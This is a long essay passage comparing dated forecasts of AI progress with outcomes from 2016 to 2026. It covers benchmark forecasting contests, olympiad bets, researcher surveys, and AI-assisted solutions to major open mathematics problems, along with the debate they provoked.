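Anyone can make the Apple puzzles harder by adding another disk, so every system and every person must fail at some point. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a slip, and the Apple team did not test any people. A collapse therefore reveals little about whether a system reasons. Whether the point of collapse would move as models improved was a more useful question. The Apple team did not say in the paper how many disks a model would have to handle to change their minds, and neither did the paper's most enthusiastic readers.

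Chollet's puzzles had a maximum score that ordinary people could nearly reach, so a model's failure was informative while it lasted, and a success was hard to dismiss. His test also had flaws. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 held models back, much as the output limit had in the Apple study. But ARC Prize's table shows how much the harness matters, whereas most people who read about the Apple result in June 2025 learned only that the models had collapsed. "The Illusion of Thinking" encouraged that impression by calling the limits fundamental.

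Chollet said in 2024 that AGI would be here when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. That standard will be harder to apply to the next test, ARC-AGI-4, which is planned for early 2027 and will require "genuinely new ideas", according to Faisal. Inventing something new is hard for most people too, so a model could fail ARC-AGI-4 without showing the kind of gap Chollet described, unless the new tasks turn out to be easy for most people.

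## Forecasts compared with results, 2016–2026

Many of the expectations that AI has contradicted were remarks, such as Coulom's "maybe ten years" for Go, and it is hard to measure how wrong they were. Since 2016, several groups have collected dated forecasts, often with probabilities, from AI researchers and experienced forecasters. Readers can use these forecasts to measure how far off people were and in which direction, and to check whether they did better the next time.

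### MATH and MMLU, 2021–2023

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. It offered prize money for predicting the best score of any AI system on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MMLU, the set of exam questions on which GPT-4 later came close to expert level. Another was MATH, which consists of problems from contests for the best American high school students. Computer science undergraduates who tried some of these problems got between 40% and 90% right.

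The best model in 2021 got 6.9%. MATH's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

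| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters also gave a probability for every possible score, and both of these results were far above the 90% interval. A forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the result will be below this interval and a 5% chance that it will be above. If forecasters judge their uncertainty well, about one result in ten falls outside. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20% on MATH.

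Hypermind's software contributed to the misses by limiting how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that this limit explained his miss on MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The actual MATH score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, four years later.

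The timing was also unlucky. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, so if Google had waited a week, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. One date shouldn't be given too much weight, but the forecasters' distributions were still too narrow. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on the LAMBADA benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Few people had tried MATH by 2021, so forecasters had little reason to be confident that scores would rise slowly.

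The other two benchmarks tested vision. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower on classifying images altered to fool the system.

Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too optimistic about MATH. They expected 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He argued that most machine learning researchers would have made worse forecasts than his, because they expected slower progress than he did. This is plausible, but he had no recorded forecasts from them to check.

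Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. The best score on MATH rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th. Both results were near the middle of his distributions, though he had slightly overestimated MATH. The forecasters on Metaculus did about as well. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he also checked whether his reasons had been correct. He had mostly named the correct sources of improvement, but had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data.

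Hypermind's forecasters did worse, although they had an extra month of information. When Steinhardt checked, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, but he had already calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%. The result was again far outside their distribution. They underestimated progress even though they had seen it exceed their forecasts on the same benchmark a year earlier.

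### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, looked for a question on which their forecasts differed. They chose whether an AI would score high enough for gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work under roughly the students' time limits. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano put the probability that an AI would do so at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%.

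In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote down in advance how he would change his forecasts if he lost the bet because an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He might raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that can do everything people can) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind somewhat less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and not at all if it won only silver.

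He also said that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so by Bayes' rule a win would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's judgement. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably move much less than Bayes' rule implied, since neither man had thought carefully about the question. Yudkowsky's 16% also meant that he thought gold was unlikely.

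In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems took two to three days. A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary English and wrote its proofs within the 4.5 hours allowed for each session. It solved five of the six problems, and the olympiad's graders gave it 35 points (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). An OpenAI model solved the same five.

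Christiano confirmed that he had lost. He had separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it, so under his own rule he had to make only the smaller update to his views.

Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had been Steinhardt's doctoral student. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes his recollection that in 2021 he forecast a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

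Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals were weak evidence of recent progress because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If so, anyone following the field closely should have done most of the revising of their expectations before July 2025. The forecasts of 2021 and 2022 were too low regardless. In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each got full marks, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

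### The tournament of 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate technology, weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions. The participants also tried to persuade one another, but their opinions hardly converged. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

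| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' four bad results are not independent, because better language models raised all four scores. A person who underestimated language models would have gotten every forecast wrong.

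Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change works well on such questions and may have helped earn superforecasters their reputation, but it seems to have made their forecasts about AI less accurate.

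The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so these scores are little help in deciding whose views on the long-term danger to trust.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another team ran the 2019 survey in the table and asked a similar question of researchers from the same two conferences as the 2016 survey.

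| Survey | Respondents | Year by which they gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | not given | 2060 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The date by which researchers expected human-level AI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 both appeared in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which appeared between the two surveys. Most respondents differed from round to round, so these results don't show whether individuals changed their minds. The 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), did include 49 people who had also given a date in 2016. Their forecasts had not changed significantly, and if anything had moved later.

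Changing the wording of the question affected forecasts much more than seven years of progress did. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which should mean about the same as doing every task. The median answer was 2138, compared with 2061 for tasks. Few respondents can have had a settled opinion if such a small change moved the answer by 77 years. Wording can't explain the later shift of 13 years, because the question stayed the same, but its effect in 2016 is a good reason not to take any single date from these surveys seriously.

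The surveys also asked about 32 smaller milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the answers with what AI had done by the middle of 2023. Some of his comparisons are:

| Milestone | Reached | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
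| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | not by mid-2023 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | not by mid-2023 | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | not by mid-2023 | 2066 | 2037 |

The 2016 group forecast well. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than it expected and six came later, and only Angry Birds fell outside the group's 90% interval. Language and programming advanced faster than these researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

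The 2022 group's forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. AI had already reached some of them when the survey was taken. For example, a program had beaten poker champions three years earlier, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027.

Respondents may have assumed that the survey would not include anything AI had already done, and so taken the question to mean something harder. But three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five other milestones that the researchers had predicted would take four to ten years. Deciding when AI has reached a milestone is also subjective. Alexander counts speech transcription as achieved when he grades the 2016 forecasts but not when he grades the 2022 ones. Counting it in both would only add another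 early success to the 2022 list.

Alexander suggests that people answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something moderately hard, and give the same number whenever they are asked. After six years, someone answering this way would predict a date six years later than before, while a researcher with a real model of progress would keep the original date unless something surprising happened. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. Such a habit would explain how the 2016 group looked so much wiser than the 2022 group without knowing more.

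The forecast for when AI would prove publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. AI reached the milestone in 2026, 11 years before the revised date.

Forecasters on Metaculus revised their predictions much more readily, but the revisions were not obviously better. The site's forecast date for general AI, under a fairly undemanding definition, fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google described PaLM, a larger language model whose results mostly fit existing trends. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then hardly changed the forecast.

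### Did forecasters correct for being too slow?

A forecaster who has repeatedly been too low should raise the next forecast until it seems as likely to be too high as too low. Some forecasters seem to have done this. In a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

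Other forecasters later seem to have underestimated progress, much as happened with MATH in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change, so later scores could be lower.

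In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

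Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, warned there in 2023 that experts would soon be surprised again, yet her own forecasts for 2026, published that January, also appear to have underestimated progress. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her forecast for METR's measure (at a 50% success rate) already seemed clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she doubted that prediction too, though she found the case less clear than she had first thought.

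Forecasters therefore seem to have corrected only partly for their earlier underestimates. They did better on benchmarks where they had recently seen scores jump, but tended to start too low again on new ones. Their overestimates mostly concerned robots, the public's reaction, and resistance to deliberate attacks, so expecting everything sooner would not have worked either.

Forecasts of broader abilities are harder to grade. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median does not show how much doubt there was. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

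The panel's 2026 survey also asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

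If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%. News reports could easily misreport this as a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2050. The 2050 date also can't be compared directly with the 2047 date from the AI Impacts survey, which asked different people about all tasks, including physical ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale that goes up to 10, on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. In nine months the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Of the public, 42% expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the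 next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's forecast was much closer. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark by July 2026.

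## Open problems in mathematics, 2025–2026

AI helped solve a Millennium Prize Problem less than a year after experts estimated a 60% chance that it would do so by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) recalls that mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. OpenAI released a solution to a second that September. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, solved a third by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

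In February 2026, Howlett had written in Scientific American that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math" (*AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). Since October, AI tools had helped settle about 100 of the 1,179 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, but mostly by finding forgotten solutions in old papers. In at least two cases, a model had written an original proof with little human help.

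Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" each result. Caution was reasonable, since a much-repeated claim about Erdős problems had turned out to be wrong the previous October. Litt had also looked at AI answers to First Proof, a test of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished work. He said a few might be correct, but the models were producing "a huge amount of garbage".

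Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reports that the 2025 Olympiad results shocked mathematicians but did not convince them that AI would matter for research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

Howlett's sentence was a fair description of February, but it was out of date 14 weeks later. In June, First Proof's organisers announced that AI systems had earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems in its second set, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

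### From May to November

| 2026 | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | an unreleased OpenAI model |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in higher dimensions | Claude Fable, prompted by Levent Alpöge |
| August | Ten major open problems in several fields | OpenAI's Astra, before its release |
| September | The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids | OpenAI |
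| October | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | an unreleased OpenAI model |
| October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge and Claude |
| November | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP | Anthropic and OpenAI models |

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems to produce the October manuscripts, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They estimate that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

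One of these results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. A formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the prediction is off by at most about x<sup>1/2</sup>. OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit of about x<sup>7/8</sup>. If x is 10<sup>16</sup>, the model's limit is about 10<sup>14</sup>, while the hypothesis gives about 10<sup>8</sup>. Even the weaker limit astonished specialists. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". The hypothesis itself was resolved six weeks later.

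In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches and steered Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had also drafted a proof of more than 900 pages, but by his own account it was far from ready.

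### What a Lean check settles

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a mathematical statement and every step of its proof. A checking program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Ordinary proofs leave out steps that experts can fill in, so experts may need months to check a long one. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long, likely more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day. It could be wrong only if all of those programs had bugs that let the same error through.

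The programs cannot check whether the statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the problem. A slightly wrong definition could lead to a valid proof of a different theorem. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) wrote in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to check this. A week later, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reported that checks had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and does not exploit a loophole in the software.

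This division of labour makes an enormous proof manageable because people have to read only the statement. The statement of OpenAI's weaker limit on the primes takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function involved. The rest of the October release was less certain at first. Only 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, and Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

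Checked proofs of open problems are much harder to explain away than the exam scores of 2023. The training data could not have contained the answers, because nobody had fully solved the problems, and lenient grading could not have inflated the results. But checking a proof in Lean does not show how it was produced. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders could not judge how much people had helped with the rest.

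### Gowers's evening in May

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are n points in a plane. Erdős posed it in 1946 (OpenAI, 2026). He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the best possible number grows more slowly than n<sup>1+δ</sup> for every fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's model found arrangements that beat this for some fixed δ. When mathematicians worked out a simplified version, they got a δ of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, which is tiny but still refutes the conjecture because it is above zero.

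OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians before releasing it and published their reactions, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. One was Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, who first heard about the result on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, because a model that could find such a proof might mean that mathematicians would soon be obsolete. The next morning he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture.

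Gowers then asked himself why. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. To make this more precise, he suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. For the unit distance result, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and use a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems instead of just one. He guessed that this list was fairly short, and that a famous 2010s proof about a related problem would have needed a much longer one.

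Other mathematicians disagreed about how hard the problem had been. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one without success, and he warned that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

Gowers used his measure to make a prediction rather than to dismiss the result. He bet that progress would not level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would find hard to explain away as easier than expected. He was right within months. The Riemann hypothesis is perhaps the best example. Neglect and a mistaken belief about the answer help explain the unit distance result, but they cannot explain this one, because mathematicians had spent more than a century trying to prove the hypothesis and were right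 that it was true.

According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he predicted in 2000 that there would be a short golden age in which computers did the boring parts of mathematics, followed within the century by a complete revolution in research. By August 2026 he had twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He described the feeling as "very strange and not particularly pleasant".

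### Marcus and the missing control group

Gary Marcus also wrote about the unit distance result in May. According to a reader who quoted him, he credited the model with "systematic and patient exploration" of techniques too exhausting to interest most mathematicians. Some commenters on his post thought OpenAI's mathematicians had probably tailored the undisclosed model to this one problem and guided it to the answer.

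The suspicion that OpenAI had tailored its model to the unit distance problem was reasonable in May, since OpenAI had not described its method, but it became less plausible as other models succeeded. Alpöge reported that Claude Fable had also solved the problem, working on its own from a generic prompt without internet access. Fable might have learned something about the published solution in training, though Alpöge said he had taken care to prevent leaks. A model tailored to one problem also could not have solved hundreds of others.

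In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major problems. Alpöge gave the same problems to Fable, which was already available, and it solved five within a day. Marcus responded that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group" and that most people had fallen for it, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Marcus was right that OpenAI could not show that Astra was a large improvement without testing an older model on the same problems with a similar budget. Mowshowitz agreed that it should have done so. But if an older model can also solve famous open problems, observers had been underestimating it. Fable's success therefore weakens the claim that Astra was special, but it is also further evidence that AI could do research mathematics. Fable did have an advantage that Astra lacked, because Alpöge chose the ten problems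 knowing that a model could solve them, which in Gowers's terms was a hint.

Marcus laughed at the announcement without saying which of these two claims he was rejecting. He wrote more carefully about Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Counterexamples and old techniques

Gowers's reason for relief soon became a common explanation of all the results. The article *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) sorts the results so far into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It argues that all were fairly low-hanging fruit and that AI had not yet developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

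The part about counterexamples fitted the two most famous results up to then, on the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, but not the later ones. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) examined the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on these problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

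The ranking favours problems that mathematicians write about a lot, which are not a random sample of mathematics. Still, the explanation would make the year's results less impressive only if it held for these problems. djbinder also found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

The claim about old techniques has held up better. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two October problems that had nothing else in common. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had spent years on one of Astra's ten problems, found that the proof started where his 2016 paper had stopped and continued with methods that specialists in other fields probably knew. Even the weaker limit on the primes seems to have come from making two existing methods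 compatible.

People also solve many problems by combining known ideas, so the critics need to say how much novelty they are asking for. In March, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told an interviewer that people prized the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Alpöge's account suggests a new connection, since he describes using tools from a different part of number theory to adapt an argument from a simpler setting. But the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say how much of it is new.

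Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, had heard objections like the one about theory before. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he says people first thought a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, and then that a machine that could win contests would never do research. Those failed predictions give some reason to doubt the objection about theory, but they don't refute it. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence in August was consistent both with a limit on AI's ability to develop new theories and with no such limit.

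Some mathematicians planned in advance to reclassify work that machines took over. In a 2014 book, Jordan Ellenberg wrote that if machines took over much of what counts as research, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation'." Yu Deng, another of the 2026 medallists, similarly predicted in July that AI would handle technical details and that mathematicians would keep redefining what a technical detail is. This reverses the usual order of the AI effect, in which reclassification follows the machine's success. Announcing the change beforehand is more honest than making it afterwards, but it also means that no result could show Ellenberg or Deng that machines had taken over the essential part of mathematics.

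### Whether a proof has to be understood

After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable as well as correct, and that millions of lines of code nobody has read do not qualify. People have valued proofs, they write, because anyone with enough training can follow one and see that the theorem is true without trusting somebody else's word.

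This objection has a long history, though it can look like an excuse when it appears just after a machine's greatest success. In 1994 William Thurston wrote that mathematicians are really looking for ways for people to understand mathematics. He had learned this from his own mistake. Early in his career he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but didn't explain his ideas well enough, and other mathematicians left the field.

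Bessis (2026) made a similar argument in *The fall of the theorem economy* in April, a month before the unit distance result. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, wrote that one of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the language for it. He feared that because outsiders see only the theorems, AI could destroy mathematics as a profession while barely touching the part he valued most.

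Thurston and Bessis were making a claim about what mathematics is for, so they could accept that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and still regret how it happened. De Toffoli and Duede make the requirement part of the definition of "proof", which makes their position harder to test. By their definition, a machine could settle every open question without proving anything. However, mathematicians have written hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold without the assumption, whether or not people call Alpöge's code a proof.

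One part of their argument, that AI's proofs give people no insight, can be tested, and the early evidence is mostly against it. Mathematicians simplified the unit distance proof before OpenAI released it, and a week later others adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. In October OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-held belief that a central logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Alpöge expects people to simplify the Riemann proof quickly too. However, Yuen, who had worked on the problem himself, could follow where Astra's proof began but not why anyone would have thought of its approach.

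In a July lecture, Tao had warned that mathematicians were "very, very close" to a major result that a machine had verified and no human could explain. The Riemann proof, which came out four months later, fitted that description. He thought mathematicians had never needed to choose between solving problems and understanding them, because solving a problem usually led to understanding it, and that they would now have to say which they wanted.

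Others objected to how OpenAI had behaved. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagined G. H. Hardy saying this to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of new theorems. But Aaronson agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better and that human understanding was worth keeping at the centre of the field, partly because people who understood the ideas in the new papers could use them.

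### LeCun on superintelligence

Three days after the Riemann announcement, *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, saw the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. Yann LeCun, his former colleague, replied that it was odd to call an AI superintelligent when it still cannot drive.

LeCun had been comparing AI with teenage drivers since at least 2022, so the objection was not new. Taken literally, it is out of date, because specialised systems already drive taxis in several cities. He presumably meant that no general system can learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. The remark is a fair reply to Wang, since superintelligence should cover more than mathematics. But it is not evidence about mathematics, and LeCun's general doubts about language models would not have led anyone to expect a proof of the Riemann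 hypothesis in 2026.

Mathematics may be a special case, because a program can check a proof and developers can train a model on an unlimited supply of such checks. Williams suggests models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz thinks many tasks in AI research can also be checked automatically, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster, so he expects similar progress there.

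### What forecasters expected

Few people had expected the Riemann hypothesis to fall so soon. The table gives some of the forecasts that Williams and Mowshowitz collected.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | a proof in the 2040s |
| Metaculus, just before the announcement | a proof in about 2035 |
| Tao, in a recent talk | an AI-assisted proof perhaps in 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026 |
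| Claude | 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window |

The Metaculus figures probably overstate the error, because many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. Mowshowitz assumes that the site's users actually expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035. A 10% forecast is also not necessarily bad just because the event happened. But the superforecasters were considering *another* Millennium problem, so they should already have known that Navier–Stokes had been solved. Their forecasts had also been too low on all four AI questions from 2022.

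Tao's guess of 2050 was casual, and his other guesses were much better. In 2023 he predicted that AI could become a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026. He seems to have predicted AI's effect on mathematicians' working lives well but misjudged how soon it would reach the hardest problems.

Claude made the least accurate forecast and added that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". When it later reviewed the error, it concluded that it should have treated the question itself as evidence that a proof was more likely, because people seldom ask about the chance of a proof within 40 days unless they have heard that one may be coming.

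Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, at dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and pointed to October's partial result. He did not predict the proof, but he had stopped assuming that no news meant no change, the mistake he had found in his 2009 forecast. The title was a joke about people who still used the phrase "stochastic parrots", though many readers took it as his own opinion of the models.

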